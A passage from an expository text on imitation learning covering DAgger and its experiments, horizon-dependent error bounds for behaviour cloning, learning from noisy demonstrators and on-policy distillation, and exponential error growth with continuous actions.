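This is linear in H if μ is a small constant. But behaviour cloning minimises ε, not ε′, and ε′ can be much larger. In the fork example, the clone with ε = 0.001 has an ε′ of 0.1, because it spends a tenth of its time on the wrong road and makes an error at every step there. The new formula then gives a loss of 1 × 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps, the same as before. To benefit from a low μ, training has to reduce the error in the states the learner itself reaches.

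### DAgger

Training a policy on the states it will reach requires knowing what the expert would do there. Ross and Bagnell's first solution was to train a separate policy for every step. The first policy learns from the expert's first action. That policy then takes the first step, the expert acts from the resulting state, and this action trains the second policy, and so on. Each policy therefore learns from the kind of states it will meet, and later policies can learn to correct the errors of earlier ones. But a one-minute drive at ten actions per second would need 600 policies, trained in order, and stopping the training early would leave the remaining steps without a policy.

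DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets a similar effect with one policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in the 2011 paper, and the survey *Physical AI* still starts from it when describing imitation with an expert on call. It works as follows:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy.
2. The current policy runs, and the program records the states it reaches.
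3. The expert labels each of these states with the action it would have taken there. The learner does not carry out these actions.
4. The program adds the labelled states to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. Supervised learning trains a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a chosen number of rounds. A validation test then selects the best policy from the sequence.

If the clone takes the wrong road in the second round, the expert labels those states "turn round", and the next policy has examples of the missing action to learn from. An optional variant uses the expert's action with probability β at each step and lowers β each round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

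The proof depends on keeping the old data. Each round tests the latest policy on states it produced itself, and retraining then picks the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. For certain well-behaved losses (strongly convex ones, which curve upwards everywhere), this way of choosing has *no regret*. Over many rounds, the average error of the policies, each in its own states, comes close to the error of the best single policy on the whole collection. Call that error ε_N. At least one policy in the sequence must be as good as the average, so its ε′ is also close to ε_N. The previous bound then gives

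J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ με_N H + a constant,

after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to μH. This is the μεH guarantee, with the imitation error now taken over the states in DAgger's collection instead of the expert's alone.

When μ is itself of order H, με_N H is of order ε_N H², so the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. For example, if the car goes over a cliff, expert labels collected during the fall won't improve the next run. More labels near the edge might still make the fatal error rarer, but each such error would do just as much damage.

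ε_N can also be larger than ε. A policy that handles the middle of the lane well may be too simple to handle the verge too, and DAgger asks it to fit both. Bagnell describes two possible outcomes: either the growing collection becomes too hard to fit, or some policy in the sequence does well. *Physical AI* likewise notes that the bound relies on a low loss being achievable in the states visited and does not guarantee performance with finite data. The convexity condition fails for most neural networks, though Bagnell reports that the method often works well without it.

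DAgger removes compounding error, but the learner still copies the demonstrator's faults. If a driver cuts every left-hand bend, the driver's labels will teach the learner to do the same. DAgger also gives every disagreement with the expert the same weight, even when both actions are optimal. Bagnell describes a variant that replaces the expert's action with an estimate of the loss the expert would later incur after each action. This concentrates learning on the errors that matter, but it can need far more data and computation.

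### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space. When a kart falls off, the game puts it back in the middle of the track. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. The learner used a linear formula to turn the colours of a 25 by 19 pixel image into a steering value five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

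Plain cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, and Bagnell puts its rate at three to four falls per lap. The expert's laps were nearly identical, so extra ones showed little about how to recover from errors. DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that randomly mixes the policies from successive rounds, still fell about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

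Cloning and DAgger received the same number of labelled images, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. Bagnell also rules out two common explanations for the clone's failure. The clone's error on held-out images was close to its training error, so it had not merely memorised the recordings. DAgger succeeded with the same kind of linear formula, so such a formula was adequate for the task. That leaves covariate shift as the likely cause. The result is unusually clear, but it comes from a single track where a fall never ended the run.

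In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner chose which of four buttons to press from 27,152 yes-or-no features of the recent screen and Mario's condition. The score was the average distance Mario travelled before dying, finishing the stage or running out of time. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Each method received 5,000 labelled states per round for twenty rounds.

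The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well in advance, so its recordings never showed Mario right next to one, and adding more recordings did not help. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the planner labelled those states and later policies learned to get free. With the learner in full control after the first round, DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980. When the planner also acted half the time in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on, it reached 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner's occasional actions produced more varied data by freeing Mario early on, though the difference in distance is small.

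The third test was reading handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous guess as an input, much as in Kääriäinen's example. A program that ignored the previous letter read 82% of letters correctly. One trained with the correct previous letter reached 83.6%, and DAgger reached 85.5%. The gain is modest because most of the input is the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes cannot change.

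### Labelling states the expert did not steer into

A planning program can label any state instantly and correctly, but people find this much harder. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) discovered this in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, when they used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly through a forest. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed, and the policy controlled only its sideways movement. In the demonstrations the pilot avoided trees early, so the recordings contained few of the hard turns that the drone needed once it was heading straight for a trunk. DAgger could supply these, but in later rounds the pilot had to label states by moving a joystick that had no effect on the drone, which was following its own policy.

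This caused three difficulties. Without seeing the effect of a command, the pilot could tell which way to turn but not how far, and often turned too much. Performance could degrade quickly once the learner copied these excessive turns, so the researchers drew a line on the video to show roughly where each command would send the drone. The pilot also reacted late when the drone did something unexpected, so the researchers collected the labels after the flight, replaying the video at a third of its speed. Finally, DAgger requires labels for every state the policy reaches, including those just before a crash, but for safety the pilot could take over or force a landing, which kept some of the most dangerous states out of the data.

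After the first round, the drone sometimes hit large trees in plain view, but by the third it rarely did. In a thick wood, at 1.5 metres per second, it flew about 40 metres between failures, compared with about 80 for the human pilot. Unlike the kart experiment, these flights do not isolate the benefit of labelling the drone's own states, because later rounds also had more data. Many of the remaining failures happened because the policy had no memory, which correct labels could not supply. The drone would avoid one tree, lose sight of it, and fly sideways into it while avoiding the next.

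Letting the expert's commands take effect only some of the time does not solve the feedback problem. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that a driver whose commands work intermittently experiences something like a steering delay and may overcorrect. In their method, the learner drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state, then the person takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during these takeovers enter the training data, so every label comes from someone in full control of the car.

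Kelly and colleagues compared behaviour cloning, DAgger and the takeover method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All three started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the test, the clone left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger left the road once and had one collision, while the takeover method never left the road or collided. Kelly and colleagues warn that so few test drives have little statistical weight. In simulation, DAgger became less stable in the later rounds, as the person's share of control fell. They suspect that worsening labels caused this, but did not test it directly.

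The takeover method relies on the person noticing danger and reacting in time, and it does not correct mediocre actions that never lead to danger. DAgger's proof does not cover this method, because the proof assumes labels from all the states the learner reaches.

### The price of a label

DAgger needs the expert to return after every round of training, whereas recorded demonstrations need the expert only once. The twenty laps of the kart experiment amount to about 67 minutes of steering, which is manageable, but the Mario experiment used 100,000 labels, which only a program could have supplied without great effort.

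A robot can save human labour by asking for help only where it is likely to matter. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests a takeover in states that are unfamiliar or risky. The method detects unfamiliar states by training several policies and checking whether their actions disagree, and it treats a state as risky when the estimated chance of completing the task is low. Disagreement between policies also helps predict danger. Kelly and colleagues recorded the level of disagreement whenever a person took over and derived a threshold from those values. In simulation, drives that started above the threshold had about twelve times as many collisions per metre as drives that started below it.

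Whether labels are worth their price depends on recoverability, as Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, show. They analyse a version of DAgger in which the expert labels just one state from each run, chosen at random. Let one such label cost k times as much as one recorded step of a demonstration, with k at least 1, and let R be the highest possible return. For the price of N labels, the guaranteed losses are at most proportional to

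μH/N for the labelling method, and

RH/(kN) for cloning with the logarithmic loss.

The labelling method has the better guarantee when k, the cost of a label relative to a recorded step, is smaller than R/μ. On a 100-step task with R = 100 and μ = 5, this holds as long as a label costs less than twenty times as much as a recorded step. If μ = 100, a label would have to cost less than a recorded step, which the analysis excludes. The comparison assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. It leaves out the cost of running the robot, which has to complete a whole run for each label.

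Li and Zhang tested the method on four simulated walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps each. The method matched or beat cloning on several tasks, with half as many labels as cloning had recorded steps. The gains were larger on the harder tasks than on easier ones such as the four-legged Ant. The experts were trained programs, so the experiment measures how many labels the method needs but not how well a person could provide them.

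## When the length of the task matters

The bound εH² limits how much a policy with imitation error ε can lose, but it doesn't show that behaviour cloning would ever produce a policy that loses that much. At the fork, the clone that sometimes turns right loses εH². But the expert turns left in every recording, so a clone that fits even one recording also turns left and loses nothing. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) make this point about Ross and Bagnell's own three-state example in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. They and others since have instead asked how much a policy cloned from n recorded runs can still lose.

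### A separate rule for every step

Rajaraman and colleagues studied tasks with a finite set of |S| states, in which the expert's action in a state may change from one step to the next. Knowing what the expert does in a state at step 12 therefore doesn't help predict what it does there at step 13. The clone copies the expert if the recordings show its current state at the current step. Otherwise it guesses, and only these guesses can be wrong.

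Suppose the expert reaches a given state at a given step with probability q. All n recordings miss that state with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so it adds at most q(1 − q)ⁿ to the expected error. This is below 1/n for every q, because the recordings usually include common states, and rare states add little to the error even when they are missing. With |S| states, the expected imitation error is at most |S|/n, so by the quadratic bound the expected loss is at most |S|H²/n.

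In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof uses tasks in which every step carries a small risk of entering a state that never came up in training, where the learner may not recover for the rest of the run. DAgger has no advantage on these tasks, since the expert cannot label a state that never came up. But if the learner knows the exact transition probabilities and the expert is deterministic, a method by Rajaraman and colleagues reduces the loss to the order of |S|H^(3/2)/n. It copies the expert in recorded states and chooses its actions elsewhere so that its runs as a whole resemble the expert's.

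Error can grow quadratically with the length of the task when every step needs its own rule. But a neural network normally uses the same parameters at every step, so what it learns at step 12 also applies at step 13.

### Counting runs instead of steps

Foster and colleagues showed that this sharing can remove the extra factor of H. Their guarantee uses three quantities besides n:

- Π is the *policy class*, the set of policies that training can choose from.
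- log|Π| is the natural logarithm of the number of policies in Π, and measures how much the data have to settle.
- R is the highest total reward that a run can earn.

The argument is short if the expert and all policies in Π are deterministic, the expert's policy is in Π, and the clone fits every recorded action. For any candidate policy, let D be the share of the expert's runs in which the candidate would disagree with the expert at least once. The candidate fits one recorded run with probability 1 − D, and all n of them with probability (1 − D)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD). There are |Π| candidates, so the chance that any candidate with a disagreement of D or more fits all the recordings is at most |Π|e^(−nD). Setting this equal to a small probability p gives D = log(|Π|/p)/n. A run without a disagreement earns what the expert would have earned, and a run with one loses at most R. So, with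 probability at least 1 − p,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ R log(|Π|/p)/n.

The error bound does not depend on H, the length of the task. The older analysis bounded the error per step, then multiplied by H to bound the share of runs that contain an error. Multiplying by H makes the bound looser than necessary, because a longer run gives a bad policy more chances to err but also provides more recorded steps that can reveal its errors.

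A task with 20 states and three actions has 3²⁰ deterministic policies, so log|Π| is about 22. With 1,000 recorded runs and p = 5%, the clone disagrees with the expert in at most 2.5% of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If the policy needs a separate rule for each of 100 steps, log|Π| rises to about 2,200 and the bound exceeds 100%, which makes it uninformative.

Most networks output probabilities, and for these Foster and colleagues use the logarithmic loss. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest logarithmic loss is the one that makes the recorded trajectories, taken whole, most probable. Cloning with this loss therefore estimates the distribution of trajectories by maximum likelihood, a standard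 statistical method whose accuracy is well understood. The usual measure of that accuracy is the squared Hellinger distance,

d² = Σ (√P_π̂(τ) − √P_E(τ))²,

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ, and P_π̂ and P_E are the probabilities that the clone and the expert produce τ. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no trajectory in common. With probability at least 1 − p, it is at most 2 log(|Π|/p)/n. Three steps turn this into a bound on the loss when the expert is deterministic:

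1. The loss is at most R times the chance that, somewhere in a run driven by the expert, the clone would have chosen a different action.
2. That chance is the same if the clone drives and the expert watches, because both produce the same drive up to their first disagreement.
3. The chance is at most 4d².

The loss is then at most 8R log(2|Π|/p)/n. The second step deals with covariate shift by moving the comparison from the expert's states to the clone's without adding a factor of H.

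The logarithmic loss also tolerates an imperfect fit. A clone that errs at a fraction e of the recorded steps can lose RHe, but if its logarithmic loss is within e of the lowest possible, the guarantee worsens only by the order of Re. This second e is the excess over a whole run, however, rather than an error rate per step. If the excess were e at every step, it would add up to He over the run, and the guarantee would again worsen with the horizon.

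### Four cases

The table gives the guarantees for a deterministic expert, leaving out constants. Π_h is the set of rules available at step h. Rewards are *sparse* if their total stays fixed as the task gets longer, as when a run either succeeds or fails, and *dense* if every step can earn up to 1, so that R = H.

| Rewards | One policy shared by all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
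| Sparse (R fixed) | R log\|Π\|/n | HR log\|Π_h\|/n |
| Dense (R = H) | H log\|Π\|/n | H² log\|Π_h\|/n |

Rajaraman's quadratic result belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. A shared policy with dense rewards still loses more reward on a longer task, but the loss stays a constant share of the total.

These results also narrow the case for querying an expert during training. With a separate policy for each step, DAgger's guarantee replaces R with the recoverability μ, which may be far smaller. With a shared policy, Foster and colleagues prove that no method can beat a loss of order H/n on all tasks, even if it can query the expert and μ = 1. Their proof needs only two states, two actions and two candidate policies. This bound is again for the worst case, and they also construct tasks where querying helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but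 its second action is easy to learn. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn how to repair it.

An expert that varies its actions is harder to copy. The main term of the guarantee becomes √(σ² log|Π|/n), where σ² is the variance in the value of the expert's chosen action, summed over the steps. This term shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. With dense rewards, σ² can be as large as H², and the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss then grows with H², even for a policy shared across steps. An expert that chooses at random between two equally good actions has σ² = 0, so this kind of variation barely weakens the guarantee.

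### Walker2d and Beam Rider

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on two tasks that they could lengthen without making them more complicated. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right. In the Atari game Beam Rider, the policy takes the screen image as input and chooses among nine actions. The experts were trained networks that always took the same action in the same state. Each clone started from random weights but had the expert's architecture, so it could represent the expert exactly. The researchers rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's average return the same at every horizon.

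Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps on Walker2d. For a given number of recorded runs, the clone's shortfall hardly changed. On Beam Rider, with 50 to 300 steps, it fell slightly as the runs got longer. They suspect it fell because longer runs contain more data, since n runs of H steps supply nH state-action pairs. The result is therefore less useful when the total number of recorded steps is fixed, because making each run ten times longer leaves a tenth as many runs and makes the bound ten times larger.

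The horizon did matter on two other tasks. A small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, and its shortfall rose clearly as the required number of symbols went from 10 to 40. A car dodging obstacles on a grid also did slightly worse on longer courses. Foster and colleagues suggest this happens because the expert's policy gets more complicated as these tasks get longer, which raises log|Π|. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, grew with the horizon, and much more for the brackets than for the car.

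Clones trained with squared error did about as well on Walker2d and on the grid, so none of this establishes that the logarithmic loss is needed in practice. It did have one practical advantage on Walker2d, where its value on held-out recordings was a good guide to the clone's return. Clones with almost the same held-out squared error could have very different returns.

### When the clone cannot represent the expert

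So far Π has always contained the expert's policy. Suppose instead that even the best policy in Π departs from the expert at a fraction ε₀ of steps. For cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions, the guarantee is then of order

RH(log|Π|/n + ε₀),

and Foster and colleagues note that this is tight in general. More recordings shrink the first term but leave RHε₀, which for dense rewards is the old quadratic bound. The logarithmic loss keeps a guarantee without H only under a stricter measure of misfit, which compares the distributions of whole trajectories. Better algorithms may not help much either. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), there is little hope that any efficient method can do substantially better than amplifying the misfit by a factor of order H in the worst case. Whether access to the expert could get round this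 barrier remains partly open.

A misfit is unavoidable when the expert acts on information that the clone lacks, as with the block outside the robot's view. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) created this situation with a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid. The experts used the simulator's full state, including the speed of every joint, while the clones received only the last three camera images. A network trained to infer the state from images had an error of 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow but 0.82 for the speed of the left ankle, on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

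Song and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The clone's shortfall rose strongly with the horizon, and DAgger's rose less. With enough capacity and information, a clone's shortfall should have stayed roughly level. Song and colleagues suggest that misfit, rather than a shortage of recordings, may be the more fundamental reason cloning gets worse on longer tasks.

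Their clones were trained with squared error, so the logarithmic-loss guarantee does not apply to them. The choice of loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Foster's squared-error clones on Walker2d showed no such growth. But the two studies used different bodies, experts and inputs. A cleaner test would train clones on the same tasks with and without the full state.

Labels from the expert cannot supply missing information. Song and colleagues prove this with a task in which each observation has a small chance of being misleading, and the state changes so randomly that earlier observations do not help. Even the best possible clone departs from the expert's behaviour by an amount that grows in proportion to H, up to its maximum. In an experiment where they disturbed the humanoid's motors at random, giving the learner more past images did not help DAgger but sometimes helped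 reinforcement learning.

Choosing a different expert helped more. With motor noise of 0.2, the best expert to copy was one trained under stronger noise than the test used. Its actions were easier to predict from the images. The advantage disappeared when the motors had no noise.

### When the demonstrations contain mistakes

All these guarantees compare the clone with whoever made the recordings. If that demonstrator slips at 10% of steps, a clone that matches it perfectly slips just as often. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ask how much data it takes to match the expert behind the slips. They model the demonstrator as

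π_δ = (1 − δ)π_E + δν.

At each step, the demonstrator follows the expert with probability 1 − δ and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν. It executes the noisy actions too, so its mistakes affect which states it reaches next.

Taking the most probable recorded action removes scattered mistakes if there are enough recordings of every state that matters. On a long task, some of those states may never be recorded. For example, a road might have H junctions, where the correct turn leads to the next junction and a wrong turn leads onto a motorway with no exits. Two candidate policies agree everywhere except at the last junction. If the demonstrator slips with probability δ at each junction, and every slip before the last one is a wrong turn, a recording has only a (1 − δ)^(H − 1) chance of reaching the last junction, where it could help to tell the candidates apart. If no recording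 gets there, the data are equally likely under both candidates, and any algorithm has to guess. Filtering the demonstrations would not help, because there would be no good ones to keep. With an expert who never slipped, one recording would be enough to tell the candidates apart.

A 100-step recording has a 37% chance of containing no slips at δ = 0.01, but only about a 1 in 38,000 chance at δ = 0.1.

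Sriraman and colleagues also prove how many recordings are enough, assuming that δ and ν are known. Their method mixes the noise into every candidate policy and picks the candidate whose noisy version makes the recordings most probable. If the policies are deterministic, the number of runs needed to bring the squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert below a is of order

n = log|Π| / (a(1 − δ)^(H + 2)).

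The informal version in the paper's introduction puts log|Π|/a in the exponent, but the theorem and its proof give the formula above.

The proof starts from Foster's result that the noisy version of the chosen policy is close to the noisy demonstrator, then works backwards from the last step to show that the clean versions are close too. Mixing the same noise into two policies can shrink the difference between them at any single step by a factor of order (1 − δ)². A difference at a later step can shrink by a further factor of 1 − δ for each earlier step, because a slip may divert the run before it gets there. Over the whole task, a difference between two policies can look smaller in the recordings by a factor of about (1 − δ)^(H + 2), so detecting it takes correspondingly more recordings.

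Separate constructions, including one like the road with H junctions, show that every method that works from recordings alone needs this many runs, which the upper bound does not show by itself. The factor 1/(1 − δ)^H stays small while δH is below about 1. At δ = 0.01, it is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000.

The worst case also assumes that a slip makes the rest of the demonstration useless. A driver who sneezes and drifts out of the lane is back within seconds, and the rest of the recording is as useful as before. A long calculation is closer to the worst case, because one wrong number early on can make every later line wrong.

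### Asking a noisy expert about the learner's own states

The number of runs needed no longer grows exponentially with the length of the task if the learner acts and the noisy expert only labels the states it reaches, as in DAgger. A wrong label then adds one bad data point but doesn't affect the rest of the run. On the road with H junctions, both candidates take the correct turn at every junction before the last, so the learner always reaches the last one. With δ = 0.1, the expert's label there is correct at least 90% of the time, so a few runs are enough to tell the candidates apart.

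Sriraman and colleagues prove that, for deterministic policies, noise in the labels hides differences between policies by a factor of order (1 − δ)² at most, whatever the horizon. They turn this into an algorithm called NAIL, which again assumes that δ and ν are known:

1. NAIL gives every policy in Π the same weight.
2. It runs a mixture of the policies in proportion to their weights.
3. The noisy expert supplies an action for each state the mixture reaches.
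4. NAIL raises the weight of policies whose noisy versions make those actions likely, and lowers the others.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for n rounds and returns the mixture from a round chosen at random.

The number of rounds needed is of order H² log|Π|/(a²(1 − δ)²), even if the expert varies its actions. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that, in general, the number must grow at least in proportion to H, one factor of H below NAIL's guarantee. Doubling the horizon quadruples the number of rounds under that guarantee, which is manageable, unlike exponential growth.

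If the expert is deterministic, a variant of NAIL needs neither δ nor ν and removes H altogether. Let α be an upper limit on δ, and let ρ be the highest probability that the noise gives to any one action. The variant needs of order

log|Π| / (a(1 − α(1 + ρ))²)

rounds, provided that α(1 + ρ) is below 1. This condition ensures that the right action is the most probable label. The expert's action has a probability of at least 1 − δ, and any other action has at most δρ. If the noise is spread evenly over ten actions, δ can be as high as 0.9. If it always picks the same wrong action, δ must stay below one half, since otherwise the mistake would be at least as common as the right action.

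### On-policy distillation

Language model developers use a similar method, *on-policy distillation*, to train a student model from a teacher. Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the student writes the response itself and learns from the teacher's predictions at each point in that response. The student therefore trains on the kind of text it will have to continue once deployed.

There are two common ways to use the teacher. In the *forward* version, the teacher supplies a next token at each point and the student raises the probability of that token. In the *reverse* version, the student proposes a token, and training makes it more or less likely depending on the probability the teacher assigns it. Both versions reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between the two models' probabilities, but the forward version averages over the teacher's tokens and the reverse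 version averages over the student's.

In standard on-policy distillation, the student generates text by sampling at random from its probabilities. Sriraman and colleagues' theory suggests generating the text the way the student will in use. In their experiments, this means *greedily*, by always taking the most probable token. They compared supervised fine-tuning with the forward and reverse versions, each with sampled and with greedy text.

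The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running total after each one. The clean teacher was almost always right. The noisy teacher replaced each digit with a random one 20% of the time, and wrote only random digits after its first mistake. A random digit can be right by chance, so the chance of a first mistake was about 17% per digit. Only about 0.3% of the noisy teacher's solutions had no mistakes.

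With the clean teacher, supervised fine-tuning learned fastest, as Foster's results would suggest. With the noisy teacher, supervised fine-tuning and both versions with sampled text learned nothing useful, while both greedy versions reached perfect accuracy. This is probably because a student that matches the noisy teacher's probabilities also makes mistakes when its text is sampled, and after the first mistake the teacher's answers are random. A greedy student avoids these mistakes once the right digit becomes its most probable one.

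The researchers designed the noise in this task to resemble the worst case in the theory, so the complete failure of supervised fine-tuning doesn't show how it would perform on ordinary imperfect data. When they varied the length from 3 to 31 numbers and the noise from 0 to 20%, supervised fine-tuning got worse mainly when the solutions were long and noisy enough that most contained a mistake. At some intermediate settings, a little noise made it learn faster. The researchers suggest that mild noise can help by exposing the student to states that a perfect solution would never reach.

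The second task was GSM-8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The teacher was Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version, which solved 9.09% of the problems before training. The teacher solved 59.89% when sampled at temperature 1. The noisy teacher was the same model sampled at temperature 4. Its text often degenerated into random characters, and it solved none of the problems.

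With the temperature-1 teacher, all four on-policy versions did much better than supervised fine-tuning, and the two forward versions reached roughly 40%. Unlike in the addition task, the on-policy methods did better even without added noise. The student is much smaller than the teacher and probably cannot represent it, so this result fits Song and colleagues' suggestion that misfit makes cloning worse on long tasks.

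With the temperature-4 teacher, supervised fine-tuning and both sampled versions ended at 0%, below the student's starting score. The greedy reverse version still improved on the untrained student. The paper is inconsistent about the greedy forward version. According to the main text, only the reverse version remained effective, but according to the appendix, both greedy versions rose above 9.09%.

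Temperature 4 also adds a different kind of noise from the one in the theorems. It flattens the teacher's probabilities but keeps their order, so the teacher's most probable token stays the same. The reverse versions use those probabilities directly, which gives them more information than a single noisy label would. That information is not enough on its own, because the sampled reverse version also had it and failed.

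## Continuous actions and exponential growth of error

The bound εH² treats every action as either right or wrong. That suits a language model, which picks tokens from a fixed list. But if the expert steers 3.2 degrees and the clone steers 3.2001, the difference adds as much to ε as a swerve into a ditch would.

### Why exact agreement is the wrong measure

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes the difficulty precise with a small learning problem. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the expert's action is a function of the state whose slope never exceeds 1. Each recording shows the exact action at a randomly chosen state. From n recordings, a learner can get within about 1/n of the expert's action. But between two recorded states the function can take infinitely many values, and no learner can guarantee any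 chance of matching the expert's action exactly. In the worst case ε equals 1 however many recordings there are, so the bound εH² is uninformative.

Foster and colleagues' horizon-free guarantee has the same weakness, because the Hellinger distance is at its maximum when two deterministic policies always choose different actions, however close those actions are. Rounding every angle to the nearest tenth of a degree would make exact agreement possible again, but it would also introduce small errors, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

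Measuring the distance between the clone's action and the expert's is more sensible, but a small distance is harmless only if a small change in one action has a small effect on the rest of the run. Suppose that changing one action by d changes the later cost by at most Ld when the clone carries on afterwards. The clone's loss is then at most L times the total distance between its actions and the expert's, measured along the expert's runs. L resembles the recoverability μ, except that μ assumes the expert takes over after a wrong action. If the clone handles its own deviations badly, L can grow exponentially with H even though the expert would recover at once.

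### A small loss and a growing deviation

Let x be a car's distance from the middle of its lane in metres, and let u be the steering correction. At each step,

next x = 1.2x + u.

The expert plays u = −0.7x, which halves the distance at every step. The clone plays u = −0.1x, which multiplies it by 1.1.

Both start one centimetre off, at x = 0.01. Along the expert's run x is 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on, and the clone's action differs from the expert's by 0.6x each time. The squared errors add up to

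0.36 × (0.01² + 0.005² + 0.0025² + …) ≈ 0.00005.

When the clone drives, its deviation is 117 times larger after 50 steps, which puts the car 1.17 metres from the middle of the lane.

The loss is tiny because the expert removes deviations so quickly that the recordings hardly contain any. The clone's error is large relative to the expert's correction, since the clone applies only a seventh of it. The loss is also a poor indicator of the point at which deviations start to grow. A clone that applies u = −0.21x has a loss of 0.00003, not much lower, yet its deviation shrinks by 1% a step.

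This example shows that a policy with a low training loss can still perform badly, but not that cloning would produce such a policy. Every recorded action is −0.7 times its state, so a learner that fits a straight line to the recordings would find the expert's rule exactly. The car is also hard to control, because x grows by 20% a step if nobody steers. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result that depends on neither of these features.

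### Two stable systems with identical recordings

A system is *stable* if the effect of a disturbance dies away. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strict version of this idea. Run the system twice, from starting states x₁ and z₁, with actions u₁, u₂, … in one run and w₁, w₂, … in the other. The system is stable if there are constants C and ρ, with ρ below 1, such that

|x_{t+1} − z_{t+1}| ≤ Cρ^t |x₁ − z₁| + C(ρ^(t−1) |u₁ − w₁| + … + ρ|u_{t−1} − w_{t−1}| + |u_t − w_t|).

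With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the effect of a nudge shrinks by 10% at each step, and about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps.

A system can be stable in *open loop*, when the actions are fixed in advance, or in *closed loop*, when a policy reacts to the state and the nudges are added to its actions. The car in the lane is unstable in open loop, stable with the expert in control and unstable with the clone. If the closed loop with the clone is stable and the clone's policy is not too steep, L stays below a constant however long the run is, and cloning is safe. But the learner can check this only if it knows how the system responds to actions, and it may not be able to learn that from a good expert's recordings.

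The proof uses two systems with an expert for each. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action has two parts, u and v. With one choice of constants, the systems are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
| Expert's v | 0.6x | 0 |

Both systems are stable without any control input. In System A, x would grow by 40% a step on its own, but a positive x makes y negative, and a negative y pushes x back down. With their experts in control, the two systems behave identically, with x going to zero at once and y shrinking to a fifth of its value at each step.

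Suppose the recordings start with x = 0. Then x stays at zero, both experts play u = −0.6y and v = 0, and nothing in the data reveals which system produced them. A smooth clone that matches these recordings must play roughly u = ax − 0.6y near the origin, where the recordings leave the number a open. Its −0.6y cancels the 0.6y in the first row of the table, and with it the push that kept x in check in System A. What remains is

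next x = (1.4 + a)x in System A, and next x = (a − 0.9)x in System B.

For x to shrink, a must lie between −2.4 and −0.4 in System A and between −0.1 and 1.9 in System B. No value satisfies both conditions, and the best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the size of x grow by 15% a step in either system. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate the expert.

This matters only if x leaves zero, so the full construction starts half the runs in another region, where the expert's first action is a complicated function of the state. The clone can learn this function only approximately, so its first step leaves x slightly off zero, and the deviation then grows. The recordings contain no information about a, so fitting them more carefully would not determine its value.

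### What the lower bound assumes

Let eₙ be the error, measured along the expert's runs, that a good learner can reach with n recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for any learner that returns a simple policy, some problem in their family causes an expected loss of at least the order of

the smaller of 1.05^H × eₙ and a fixed ceiling.

The ceiling depends on how steep and how sharply curved the clone's policy is allowed to be. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If eₙ falls in proportion to 1/n, a learner on a 200-step task could need 17,000 times as many recordings as one would estimate from its training error. The figure 1.05 is specific to this construction, and errors on a real robot may grow at a different rate.

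The bound applies to any training method that uses only the expert's recordings. Offline reinforcement learning does not escape it, even when it knows the cost function. The ways out come from changing what the learner knows, what the recordings contain or what kind of policy it may return:

| The bound assumes that | It no longer applies if |
|---|---|
| the learner does not know how the system responds to actions | the learner knows, and considers only policies that keep the system stable |
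| the learner cannot act in the system or question the expert during training | training includes such interaction |
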